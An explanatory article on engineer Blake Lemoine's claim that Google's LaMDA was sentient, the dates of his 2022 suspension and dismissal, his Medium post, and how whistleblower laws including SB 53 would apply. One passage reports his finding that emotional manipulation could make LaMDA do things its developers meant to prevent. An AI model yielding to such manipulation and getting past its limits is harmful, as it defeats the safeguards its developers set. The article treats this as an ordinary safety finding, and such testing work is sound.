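# Blake Lemoine's post "May be Fired Soon for Doing AI Ethics Work" and his dismissal from Google

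## Blake Lemoine, LaMDA and the events of 2021 and 2022

Blake Lemoine is a software engineer who worked at Google from 2015 until the company dismissed him on 22 July 2022. In his last year there he tested LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), an unreleased Google chatbot system, and came to believe that it was sentient, or able to have feelings or experiences. Google disagreed. On 6 June 2022 the company put him on paid administrative leave and told him that he had broken its confidentiality policy. The same day he published a post on the blogging site Medium titled "May be Fired Soon for Doing AI Ethics Work".

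In the post's title, Lemoine accuses Google of retaliation, which means punishing an employee for raising a concern, whatever reason the employer gives. Assessing that accusation requires knowing what he had said and done by 6 June, and several news reports of the time put the events in the wrong order.

### What LaMDA was

LaMDA, which Google announced in May 2021, was a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. According to Google's *LaMDA*, it differed from most other language models because its training text included dialogue. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described the system in a technical paper, *LaMDA*. They built versions of several sizes, the largest with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns), and trained them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in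 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages. Paid raters then talked with the system and rated its replies for sense, specificity, interest and safety. The researchers used those ratings to train the model to score its own candidate replies, so that it could discard unsafe ones and choose the best of the rest.

The system took on roles easily. In one experiment, Thoppilan and colleagues opened conversations with a single greeting in the voice of Mount Everest, and raters judged 91% of LaMDA's messages consistent with that role. The researchers also warned that users tend to credit such programs with human traits even when they know they are not talking to a person. One of the paper's many co-authors was Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who later rejected Lemoine's claim.

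In May 2022 Google presented a second version of LaMDA and said that small groups of people would be able to try it, according to 9to5Google's *Google engineer claims that its LaMDA conversation AI is ‘sentient,’ industry disagrees*. LaMDA was still an internal tool that June, so hardly anyone outside the company could hold a conversation like Lemoine's and compare the results.

### How Lemoine came to test it

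Lemoine described his career at Google in a 2023 interview with the technology site Futurism. He had worked on an internal project that looked for gender bias in performance reviews. From 2016 he was a beta tester for the laboratory behind LaMDA, and he advised its staff on how to use an algorithm he had invented to reduce bias. In 2021 Google was checking whether LaMDA was safe enough for its products, and the safety team could not find anyone to examine bias. A vice president asked Lemoine's manager, who offered Lemoine for the work. He was never on the team that built LaMDA, but for one quarter his job included evaluating it. He put the system through a range of conversations and activities, noted problematic output and passed it to the builders so that they could retrain the system.

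The sources differ a little on when this began. Lemoine spoke of a safety effort in the middle of 2021, while BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022) reports that he started in the autumn, with tests for hate speech. He was then a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. Once the dispute was public, Google stressed that it had employed him as an engineer, not an ethicist, according to The Irish Times' *Google engineer put on leave after saying AI chatbot has become sentient*.

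### The claim and Google's review

Part of the bias testing was to ask LaMDA about religions and look for prejudice in the answers. Lemoine, who calls himself a Christian mystic priest, told NPR that he went on to other religious topics "just for my own personal edification", and that one day LaMDA produced the statement that it had a soul. The interview appears in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022). The title of his post describes his work as AI ethics. The bias tests clearly fit that description, but by his account the conversations about souls, which led to the dispute, began as private curiosity.

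LaMDA's replies also touched on rights and personhood. Lemoine concluded that Google should ask for the system's consent before running experiments on it. After his dismissal, he told TechTarget in *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI* that he spent 15 to 30 seconds before each experiment explaining its purpose and asking permission. One experiment tested whether emotional manipulation could make LaMDA do things its developers had meant to prevent. He said that it could, which is an ordinary safety finding that holds whether or not the system felt anything.

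He was less consistent about what his belief rested on. In June 2022 he stressed that it came from his religion and not from scientific understanding, according to a news report that Mind Matters (2022) quoted. He described it to TechTarget as a working hypothesis, backed by some inconclusive evidence, which he wanted Google to study further. The two views are compatible, but his managers could fairly have wondered whether he was presenting a research finding or a religious belief.

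Lemoine put the case to executives in April 2022 in a shared document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), which is headed "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know" and lists an unnamed Google collaborator as co-author. Most of it is an interview with LaMDA that the two assembled from four conversations Lemoine held on 28 March and five the collaborator held on 30 March. They cut the material for length, reordered some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, which they marked as edited. They wrote that LaMDA's replies were verbatim, except that they had sometimes joined several into one. They linked the raw transcripts so that colleagues could check the editing.

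The introduction is more cautious than the headlines that followed. Lemoine and his collaborator wrote that they could not answer the question of sentience definitively, and they asked Google to take it seriously. They pointed to LaMDA's inventive use of language, its descriptions of its own feelings and its accounts of an inner life of worry, memory and meditation. But the interview has an obvious weakness as evidence, because Lemoine suggested near the start that LaMDA was sentient. He wrote that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA replied, "Absolutely." LaMDA would play a mountain after one line of greeting, so it could be expected to go along with Lemoine's suggestion.

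Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, Google's head of responsible innovation, both rejected Lemoine's claim, according to Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022). Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns under the company's AI Principles and told him that the evidence did not support them. Lemoine told TechTarget that the head of responsible innovation made the decision, and that when he asked what would change her mind, she replied, "Nothing. Programs can't be sentient." His is the only account of that conversation on record. He acknowledged that he had attended none of the executive meetings and did not know the reasons for the decisions made there. He also said that some colleagues took his data seriously and changed how they worked on the system.

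Most outside experts sided with Google. They pointed out that LaMDA had learned to imitate human conversation, and that people often talk about loneliness, fear and death, so its training should lead it to make fluent statements about feelings, and these were not a sign that it had any. The psychologist Gary Marcus made this argument in Kahn's (2022) survey of reactions, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, and Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, made much the same one. This does not settle the employment question, since an employer can punish someone for raising a mistaken concern as easily as a sound one.

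### Escalation inside the company

Lemoine also told executives as senior as Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, that he believed LaMDA was a child of seven or eight, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. He told NPR that one vice president laughed at him and said Google did not take souls seriously.

In a blog post that BigDATAwire quoted, Lemoine wrote that staff had earlier laughed at his concerns, and that he had then used "outside consultation", including help from Mitchell, to run experiments and gather enough evidence to escalate. If the escalation he meant was the April document, he was discussing his work on LaMDA with people outside Google more than a month before his suspension. Google had fired Mitchell in February 2021, so she was an outsider by then.

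Lemoine's relations with the human resources department were bad by the spring. He said that its staff had repeatedly questioned his sanity and asked whhe had seen a psychiatrist recently, and he accused the department of discriminating against his religious beliefs. Deccan Herald states as fact, without giving a source, that the company also suggested he take mental health leave in the months before his suspension. The suggestion could have been clumsy concern for an employee who believed a program was a child, or a way of getting a persistent critic out of the office. If the report is accurate, Google was thinking about his absence from work before the events of June.

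### The sequence of June and July 2022

Lemoine had also involved a lawyer. According to Lodewick (2022), in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, Lemoine said that he had invited the lawyer to his house to talk with LaMDA, and that LaMDA had then chosen to retain him. The reports don't date the visit, but it almost certainly came before 6 June, because Lemoine had no access to LaMDA while on leave. He said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began to make filings. Google denied this. Before his suspension, Lemoine also spoke to representatives of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical activities at Google, according to The Irish Times.

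The dates are firmer from the start of June. On 2 June, Lemoine published a Medium post about religious discrimination, a grievance that AI and Faith described as extending beyond LaMDA to his wider experience at Google. He said that on Sunday 5 June he gave documents to a US senator's office as evidence of religious discrimination by Google and its technology, so his complaint to the senator seems not to have been mainly about sentience. The New York Times report does not name the senator or show that Google knew he had handed over the documents when it acted the next day.

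Google suspended Lemoine on Monday 6 June, a date he gave to the New York Times, according to Business Insider's *A Google engineer claimed the company's AI chatbot was sentient* (2022), and to the Washington Post, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google suspends researcher who claims one of its AI systems is now* (2022). He had his last conversation with LaMDA the same day, and later described it as the fourth in a series of guided meditation lessons. BusinessTech's *Google suspends engineer who claimed AI bot had become sentient* (2022) reported that in his Medium post of that day he compared his position with that of colleagues such as Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed after they raised concerns.

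In the same few days, Lemoine sent a message titled "LaMDA is sentient" to an internal Google mailing list on machine learning with 200 members. He closed by asking them to take good care of LaMDA "in my absence". The Irish Times reports that he sent it before his suspension but does not give the day. The closing words suggest that he already knew or expected that he was about to lose access, which points to 6 June or very shortly before. Because the list was internal, the message did not itself disclose anything to outsiders.

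The affair stayed largely out of the news for the rest of that week. On 9 June, Agüera y Arcas, the vice president who had turned Lemoine down, published an essay in the Economist recalling his own first use of LaMDA: "I increasingly felt like I was talking to something intelligent." ABC7 News' *No, Google's AI is not sentient* quoted the line. He was describing intelligence, not sentience, but his reaction was evidently partly similar to Lemoine's.

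The story became public on Saturday 11 June, when the Washington Post published its article about Lemoine and he posted the LaMDA interview on Medium. Pasanek, who keeps an academic database of metaphors, dates the transcript to that day, and Live Science gives the same date for the tweet in which Lemoine shared it. In the tweet, he wrote that Google might call this sharing proprietary property, but he called it sharing a discussion with a coworker. He told the Post that he hoped to keep his job.

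Much of the coverage then reversed cause and effect. The Irish Times wrote that Google had placed Lemoine on leave after he published the transcripts, Michigan Public put the leave after both the transcript and the Post's article, and Live Science dated the suspension to Monday 13 June. None of these accounts can be right, because the Post's article of 11 June already reported the suspension. Lemoine released the interview five days after Google put him on leave on 6 June, so any breach of confidentiality Google had in mind then must have happened earlier. Google could, however, have treated the release as a further ground when it later decided to dismiss him.

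Google dismissed Lemoine on Friday 22 July, after 46 days of leave. He disclosed the dismissal a few hours later while recording a podcast with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who published the first report that day in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022). Google confirmed the dismissal the same day in a statement citing violations of company policy. Reuters reported the statement, and Dawn carried it the next morning in *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022).

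## What Lemoine's post said and what his own account can show

Lemoine wrote his post on the day his leave began, so it records how he understood the suspension before the publicity of the following weekend. The wording below comes from news reports that quoted or described the post.

### The argument of the post

Lemoine wrote that Google had put him on leave "in connection to an investigation of AI ethics concerns" he had been raising inside the company. He said Google frequently used such leave "in anticipation of firing someone", usually when managers had made their decision but "do not quite yet have their legal ducks in a row". He wrote that they would pay him for a few more weeks and then tell him what they had already decided. Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic* contains the longest quotation from the post.

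City A.M.'s *Google engineer put on paid leave after outing AI chatbot as ‘sentient’* quotes a more accusing passage, in which Lemoine wrote that Google was preparing to fire "yet another AI Ethicist for being too concerned about ethics" and that the public had a right to know how irresponsible the company was being with "one of the most powerful information access tools ever invented". According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he cited Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the former leaders of Google's Ethical AI team, as earlier cases. He argued that Google disregards its ethics researchers' concerns and punishes them for speaking up.

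None of the quoted lines mentions LaMDA or sentience, so someone who read only those lines might think the dispute was about bias in a search engine.

Lemoine's post mentioned Google's explanation, an alleged breach of confidentiality, as Bloomberg News reported in an article that ITPro Today carried on 13 June 2022. His case therefore depends on that explanation being a pretext. His phrase "an investigation" doesn't help him much, because he doesn't say whose investigation he meant. If he meant his own inquiry into LaMDA, for which he acknowledged using "outside consultation", the sentence fits Google's version about as well as his.

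### The prediction

Google dismissed Lemoine 46 days after the post. He was right about the outcome and roughly right about the few weeks of pay, and Fox Business reported that he appeared to refer back to the post in a tweet the next day. But the dismissal doesn't show whether Google was punishing him or had found a serious breach of its rules, since it would probably have dismissed him in either case.

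A dismissal is weak evidence of an employer's motive, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company puts 200 engineers on leave, 100 to punish them for raising concerns and 100 because it sincerely suspects a breach of confidentiality. It then dismisses 95 of the first group and 80 of the second. Of the 175 who lose their jobs, 95 have suffered retaliation, or 54%. The figure was 50% before the dismissals, so learning that an engineer was dismissed should raise an observer's estimate by only about four percentage points. In general, the odds of retaliation are multiplied by the ratio of the two dismissal rates, which here is 95/80, or about 1.2. If the company dismissed only half of the engineers it sincerely suspected, the ratio would be 1.9 and the estimate would rise to 66%, which is some evidence of retaliation but far from proof.

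If leave at Google usually ends in firing, as Lemoine says, then employees on leave tend to lose their jobs whatever the reason for the leave, and his dismissal is even weaker evidence of why the company wanted him gone. He also published the LaMDA interview on 11 June, during his leave, and even a company with no wish to punish him for his views would have been more likely to dismiss him after that.

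He also claimed, more specifically, that Google had already decided to fire him by 6 June. His dismissal 46 days later can't confirm this, since that is long enough for either a real investigation or a sham one. A dated internal message would be good evidence, as would figures on how many employees return from this kind of leave. Lemoine, who had not attended the executives' meetings, offered neither in his interview with TechTarget. His description of Google in that interview was more guarded than the single settled decision in his post. He called the company a collection of individuals with their own motives, including lawyers who cared about legal precedents.

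### Whether he was doing "AI ethics work"

Google responded to the word "ethicist" by saying that it had employed Lemoine as a software engineer, which seems accurate as a description of his job title. AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022) also calls him a software engineer in its account of an article that Gebru and Mitchell published in the Washington Post on 17 June. Lemoine had cited Gebru and Mitchell as precedents, but they did not support his conclusion. They had predicted in an earlier paper that people would mistake such systems for sentient ones, and they treated his claim as an example of that mistake.

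Lemoine told TechTarget, "I am an AI ethicist", and said he was assigned to test LaMDA's safety boundaries. The second claim is fairly well supported. By his account, bias testing was part of his job for one quarter, and the interviewer in Mind Matters' *Blake Lemoine Bingecast* (2024) took it as given that finding bias had been his task. The tests covered sexual orientation, gender, identity, ethnicity and religion. An engineer can do ethics work, and suffer retaliation for it, without the title of ethicist. Google's answer is therefore accurate but mostly irrelevant, unless the company meant that investigating sentience was not his job.

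On that narrower question Google has a better case. Lemoine was assigned to look for faults that the builders could correct. He took up the sentience inquiry himself, and in his interviews he does not describe anyone assigning it. The inquiry also seems to have continued after the assignment ended. If he began testing in the autumn of 2021, one quarter's work would have ended by about February 2022, but the conversations he showed to executives date from the end of March.

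Developers often test a system by comparing versions and measuring which does better. Lemoine told TechTarget that such methods become much less useful once a system has something comparable to emotions or motives, and that Google should use methods from psychology instead. On this view, anyone responsible for LaMDA's safety had a reason to ask about its inner states.

Lemoine later told Futurism that developers had trained LaMDA to help users with their needs. By his account, the system concluded that mental health needs matter most and that it should therefore psychoanalyse people. He said he raised the danger with Google. The concern is serious and falls well within AI ethics, but a tester could find the fault by reading LaMDA's replies, without deciding whether it felt anything.

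After his dismissal, Lemoine gave more weight to these ordinary concerns. In an Insider interview reported by Fortune (2022), he said that the training data left out many of the world's cultures and that the resulting AI would be "biased towards rich, white Western values". Google replied that LaMDA had gone through 11 ethics reviews. Lemoine told TechTarget that AI personhood and AI rights were "never my focus". That is hard to accept, because he had sent 200 colleagues a message titled "LaMDA is sentient" and had invited a lawyer to talk with the system. In June he had also argued for LaMDA's rights based on his "personal practice and ministry as a Christian priest", according to Axios' *AI, cult charges embroil Google in religious controversies*.

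### Research on AI consciousness by 2026

The question Lemoine raised has since become much more respectable. In March 2023, Fortune (2023) still stated flatly in an article about him that the models behind ChatGPT, Bing and Bard could not feel emotions and were not sentient. Three years later, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, appointed the Cambridge academic Henry Shevlin to a new post of Philosopher. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reported that he would start in May 2026 and work on subjects including machine consciousness.

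Lucius Caviola, a Cambridge professor, said that several researchers at Google now focus directly on the question, according to *Блейка Лемуан попереджав людство, що ШІ може бути свідомим* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Washington Post reporting from July. DROIDS Newsletter's *Tech Giants Openly Explore Whether AI Could Be Conscious* reports that Anthropic and Meta have hired for similar work. Outside the companies, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the biologist Richard Dawkins have voiced views like Lemoine's, according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*.

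None of this shows that Google was wrong about LaMDA in 2022. A company can study whether AI might be conscious without believing that it is, and neuroscientists remain generally sceptical even about today's models, which are far more capable than LaMDA was. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, uses his case to describe a general problem: the most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, others correctly dismiss it, and the subject then becomes hard to raise again even after the technology has improved. On that account, Lemoine was wrong about LaMDA, but the question was still worth considering later.

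Even if Lemoine's theory had been correct, Google could have dismissed him for a breach he really committed, so the employment dispute would remain open. The recent hiring makes one part of his story look worse for the company. If the head of responsible innovation really told him that no evidence could change her mind, she was treating as closed a question that Google now pays people to study. This bears on how fairly Google heard him, but much less on why it suspended him. The jobs also differ, since Shevlin (2026) lists machine minds in his CV as part of his work at Google DeepMind, whereas Lemoine was assigned to work on bias.

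### Religious discrimination and the "coworker"

Lemoine made a different complaint in other statements from June 2022. According to Live Science's *Google AI 'is sentient,' software engineer claims before being suspended*, he used his Medium post of 2 June to complain that coworkers and executives had discriminated against him for his beliefs as a Christian mystic. He also wrote on LinkedIn that executives had dismissed his claims about LaMDA "based on their religious beliefs". He seems to have meant their belief that only humans can be sentient, since he told TechTarget that the head of responsible innovation held this as a matter of faith.

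The complaint is compatible with the 6 June post, but it suggests other motives for Google. Forcing Lemoine out because of his religion would be discrimination, and punishing him for complaining about that would be retaliation, though not for AI ethics work. The timing fits a reprisal for the complaint somewhat better than one for his views on sentience. Executives had known those views since April, while the suspension came four days after he publicly accused Google of discrimination and, as Deccan Herald reported, one day after he says he gave a senator's office documents to support the accusation. But the timing is weak evidence, because he had also been discussing LaMDA with outsiders. And in the passages that reporters quoted from the 6 June post, he blamed the leave on AI ethics and did not mention religion.

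When Lemoine published the interview on 11 June, he defended it as a discussion with "one of my coworkers". This defence depended on LaMDA being a person, which was in dispute. Even if Google had agreed that it was, discussing an unreleased product with a coworker does not entitle an engineer to publish the conversation. A human coworker also took part in the interview. Lemoine told TechTarget that he had removed this collaborator's name from the transcript, so he evidently understood that a colleague might have an interest in privacy.

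The remark was still probably sincere, because Lemoine had treated LaMDA as a colleague well before he needed a defence. At the start of the transcript, he introduces himself and his collaborator as engineers and asks whether LaMDA would like to work with them on a project.

Shortly after his dismissal, he gave TechTarget a franker justification. He said the public learns what happens inside AI companies only through engineers "choosing to put their careers on the line by going rogue". This agrees with the line in his post about the public's right to know. It is a serious argument for disclosure, but in making it he comes close to conceding that engineers who disclose this information break their company's rules.

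### The claimed effect on LaMDA's release

Lemoine has also said that his concerns held back a Google product. If that is true, the company took him seriously and had a commercial reason to resent him.

Lemoine's accounts of how he affected Google's AI releases differ. In the summer of 2022 he told TechTarget that his data had made Google "pump the brakes even more". In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported his claim that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, but decided against it after his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. Fox Business also ran the article, under the title *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. A month later he told Futurism that Google had been about to release something in the autumn of 2022 and had deleted it, partly because of safety concerns he had raised. He may have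 been describing two separate releases. If he was describing the same one, his accounts differ by several months on the date, and the reason changes from controversy over his conclusions to the safety concerns he had raised.

Lemoine was the Journal's only source for the May 2022 release. Its reporting from other people suggests that Google needed little persuading to hold the chatbot back. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who developed the chatbot, had pushed for years to release it to the public. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said that Google's leaders rejected even a limited release of an early version because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left in frustration in late 2021, months before Lemoine sent executives his document. Google still went ahead in May 2022 with its plan for small trials of LaMDA,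 so any retreat that month was only partial.

There is better support for the weaker claim that the dispute helped make executives wary of showing such products to the public. Current and former employees were among those who told the Journal that this wariness came from years of controversy over AI, including Lemoine's public firing. But that effect came too late to explain why Google suspended him.

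In June 2022 Lemoine called Google irresponsible, but by 2023 his view had softened. He told Futurism that year that the company was acting in "what they believe is a safe and responsible manner" and had spent two years making its chatbot safer before releasing it. This later account is hard to reconcile with the post's description of a company that disregards ethical concerns. It doesn't rule out retaliation, since managers can act on a warning and still punish the employee who gave it.

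## Google's confidentiality reason and the July dismissal

Google said it placed Lemoine on leave and then dismissed him because he had shared information he had a duty to protect. The company never published the details of these disclosures, but Lemoine openly described most of them.

### What Google said in June and July

In June Google publicly addressed Lemoine's sentience claim but said little about his employment. Its spokesman Brian Gabriel told the Washington Post that the company had informed Lemoine there was no evidence for the claim "(and lots of evidence against it)", as Fortune reported. When Bloomberg News asked about the suspension, Google replied that it does not comment on personnel matters, according to BusinessTech's copy of the report. Bloomberg took the confidentiality reason for the suspension from Lemoine's Medium post, while Deccan Herald attributed it to Google's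 human resources department. Neither report quotes Google on what he had shared or with whom.

Kahn gave a longer list of reasons on 13 June. He wrote that Google said it had placed Lemoine on leave for leaking confidential information and for provocative actions, including trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot and talking to members of the House Judiciary Committee. But Kahn does not quote the company or name a spokesperson, and Bloomberg reported the same day that Google had refused to discuss the suspension. He may have been summarising events before the leave rather than Google's stated grounds for it. The difference matters legally because an employer that says it punished someone for talking to Congress may be describing retaliation.

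On 22 July, Google gave a further statement to Kantrowitz's newsletter, Big Technology, and emailed part of it to Reuters, whose report appears in Israel Hayom's *Google fires engineer who claimed company's AI chatbot 'sentient'* (2022). The longest quotation is in NTD's *Google Fires Engineer Who Warned That Company's AI Bot Is 'Sentient'* (2022). Google said that it had found Lemoine's claims about sentience "wholly unfounded" and had "worked to clarify that with him for many months". It said it was regrettable that he "still chose to persistently violate clear employment and data security policies", including the need to safeguard product information.

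Google's statement lacks most of the details an outsider would need to check it. Google did not identify the information, the recipients or the dates, or say whether the breaches came before the leave, during it or both. The word "persistently" implies several breaches. The "lengthy engagement" Google described was about whether LaMDA was sentient, so the statement does not establish that anyone had warned Lemoine about sharing information. A record of such a warning would have made the company's case much stronger.

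Lemoine told the Washington Post that he received a termination email that Friday, along with a request for a video call. He asked to bring a third party to the call, and Google apparently refused, according to Computing's *Google fires engineer who said company's AI is sentient*. An employer might refuse for many reasons, so the refusal is weak evidence about Google's motive for firing him.

### The disclosures

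News reports attribute six disclosures to Lemoine. They date the disclosures unevenly, and in several cases he is the only source. A photograph in BBC's *Blake Lemoine* (2022) is one clue to when he began working with the press. It was taken for the Washington Post in San Francisco on 9 June, two days before the newspaper published its article.

| Recipient | Date | Reported by | Lemoine's version |
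|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts, including Margaret Mitchell | Probably before his April 2022 document | BigDATAwire, quoting his blog | He needed outside help to gather evidence for executives |
| A civil rights lawyer | Undated, almost certainly before 6 June | Lodewick | LaMDA asked for a lawyer and hired him; Lemoine made the introduction |
| House Judiciary Committee representatives | Before 6 June | The Irish Times and Kahn | He was reporting unethical activities at Google |
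| A US senator's office | 5 June | Deccan Herald | The documents were evidence of religious discrimination |
| The Washington Post | By 9 June; article published 11 June | Fortune and BBC | The public had a right to know how Google was behaving |
| The public, through the LaMDA transcript | 11 June | Live Science | He was sharing a discussion with a coworker |

The first four disclosures probably all came before the leave, so Google could have suspected a breach by 6 June without the transcript. It is harder to judge how serious they were. Lemoine might have revealed nothing secret by talking to Mitchell about how to test a chatbot, but he could have revealed a good deal by giving documents to a senator's office. No public evidence shows which disclosures Google had discovered by that date. Lemoine may also have been in contact with the Washington Post before his leave, but the photograph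 does not show whether he was.

The lawyer's visit is the clearest case of an outsider gaining access to LaMDA. Lodewick reported that Lemoine objected to claims that he had hired the lawyer, telling Wired that this was "factually incorrect", that LaMDA had asked him to find an attorney, and that he was "just the catalyst". Google could treat the visit as a breach of confidentiality no matter who had asked for the lawyer.

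Lemoine also said that the lawyer had started "filing things on LaMDA's behalf". Christian's *Google Engineer Says Lawyer Hired by “Sentient” AI Has Been “Scared Off” the Case* describes a reporter's later attempt to find the lawyer. Lemoine would not name him, but described him as a small-time civil rights attorney who had backed off when "major firms" threatened him and he began to fear disbarment. Lemoine had not spoken to him for a few weeks and could not say whether he still represented LaMDA. None of these reports identifies a court or agency that received a filing. The claim that Google was reacting to legal action on LaMDA's behalf therefore depends on Lemoine's word, and Google denied sending the cease-and-desist letter he described.

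### How the order of events went wrong

The mistaken claim that Google suspended Lemoine for publishing the transcript appeared by 12 June, the day after he published it. Fortune wrote that day that he had gone on leave after publishing the transcripts, and credited the Washington Post. Silicon Republic's *Google sidelines engineer who claims AI chatbot is sentient* (2022) gave the same sequence of events on 13 June. The Daily Star's *Google engineer sent on leave after claiming “AI chatbot thinking like humans”* took this account from the Guardian. Lodewick repeated it on 23 June, again crediting the Post. TechSpot went further, writing that Google was "especially upset" about the published conversations and describing them as the breach of confidentiality.

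The Post's article already described the leave, so the confusion more likely began with the document Lemoine had shared with executives in April. That document contained the same interview, and the Post had reported on it too, according to CNN. A reporter working quickly could easily have confused sharing the interview inside Google in April with publishing it in June. This is an inference, but outlets appear to have reused old text. In late July, Fox Business still wrote that Lemoine had published the transcripts "late last week", about six weeks after he did so.

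Some later reports had the facts right. Fox Business said that Google had placed Lemoine on leave for talking to people outside the company, and the BBC reported that the leave began before he published the transcript.

The mistake does not seem to have come from Google. None of the company's quoted statements from June or July gives the transcript as the reason for the leave. Gabriel's comments were about sentience, and the July statement does not mention the transcript. Even Kahn's list, the most detailed set of reasons anyone attributed to Google, includes the lawyer and the House committee but not the transcript.

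The leave and the dismissal may therefore rest on different conduct. By 22 July Google also had the Washington Post article, the transcript and several weeks of further interviews to consider. It had also broadened its stated reason from a violation of one confidentiality policy to persistent violations of employment and data security policies. American courts often treat a changing explanation as a sign that an employer is hiding its real reason. Here there is an innocent explanation, because Lemoine disclosed much more between the leave and the dismissal. But if Google had already decided by 6 June to dismiss him, as he claimed in his post, the later disclosures cannot explain that decision.

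### When the law protects a disclosure

Employers can generally dismiss employees for breaking confidentiality rules, even when the employees believe they are acting in the public interest. The main exception is a protected disclosure, a report of suspected wrongdoing that the law forbids employers to punish. Google has its headquarters in California, so the first law to consider is the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

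California's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) bars employers from having a rule that prevents employees from disclosing certain information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects giving information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. Subdivision (b) prohibits retaliation for such disclosures, even if the employer merely believes that an employee has made one or may make one. Lemoine would therefore not have needed to show that Google knew exactly what he gave the senator's office, but he would have needed some evidence that Google suspected him of making such a disclosure.

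His claim about sentience fits this law badly. Executives were suitable people to tell, but the reports do not mention any statute that Google would have broken by experimenting on LaMDA without its consent. A sincere moral objection is not enough, because section 1102.5 covers violations of law and not dangers that are still legal, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. His contact with the House committee raises a similar problem. A committee conducting an inquiry could well count as a public body, but according to the reports, Lemoine complained to its representatives about unethical activities, which are not necessarily illegal.

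Religious discrimination is a better subject for a protected disclosure because federal and state law prohibit it in employment, so the documents Lemoine gave the senator's office are the outside disclosure most likely to be protected. However, it is doubtful that one senator's office is a "government or law enforcement agency". A discrimination complaint to someone inside Google with authority to investigate would meet the requirement about recipients more easily. Lemoine's best-protected disclosure may therefore have been an internal complaint, which would not have broken the confidentiality policy. Employment law separately forbids reprisals for complaining about discrimination.

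The recipients listed in section 1102.5 do not include the outside experts, the Washington Post or the public. Subdivision (g) also exempts employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, and Google might have invoked this exemption if the material qualified as trade secrets.

One protected disclosure would not have excused all the others, so a court would have had to separate Google's motives. Under California law, as LawAI explains, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. Google would have had a good defense for the July dismissal, because Lemoine had published an interview with an unreleased product. The leave would have been harder to defend unless Google showed what it knew on 6 June.

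Federal law, in section 1833(b) of Title 18, exempts people from trade secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *§ 1833. Exceptions to prohibitions*. The same office's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* adds that the sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The provision also allows disclosure in a court filing made under seal.

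Giving the documents to the senator's office could qualify for the immunity if Lemoine did so in confidence and only to report illegal discrimination. Lemoine told Christian that he was not the lawyer's client, but the immunity covers disclosures to "an attorney", who need not be the employee's own. The purpose of the visit is a bigger obstacle, because Lemoine said it was meant to find representation for LaMDA. Publishing the transcript plainly falls outside the immunity because it was not a confidential disclosure.

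Even if Lemoine's disclosure had met every condition of section 1833(b), that would not necessarily have prevented his dismissal. The provision protects people from criminal and civil liability under trade secret law, but it does not forbid employers to dismiss them. It would have been useful to Lemoine if Google had sued him over trade secrets, or if he had sued for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation and needed to use secret material in court.

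### Whether SB 53 would cover such a case

California has since enacted whistleblower rules for AI companies in SB 53 (2025), signed into law on 29 September 2025. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. LaMDA's training used far fewer. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For LaMDA's 137 billion parameters and a generous 3 trillion tokens, this gives about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly one fortieth of the threshold.

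LaMDA's size would not automatically rule out whistleblower protection in a similar case today, because the rules cover risks from any foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) made by a frontier developer. A tester of a small system could be protected if the company had also trained a much larger one. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, though Google may have since met the definition with newer models.

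The harder requirements concern the employee and the subject of the report. SB 53's special protection covers staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI considers this definition unclear, and a court could decide either way about someone assigned to test for bias. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of the act's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also have one of a few listed causes, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

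Lemoine's complaints about sentience, religious discrimination and cultural bias would not meet that standard. His finding that emotional manipulation could make LaMDA break the limits its developers set is closer to the law's subject, but he would have had to connect it to a catastrophe on that scale. He would also have had to report it to someone SB 53 covers, which means the state attorney general, a "federal authority" or certain people inside the company. LawAI warns that a federal authority may not include members of Congress, and that the act does not explicitly protect public disclosure even in an emergency.

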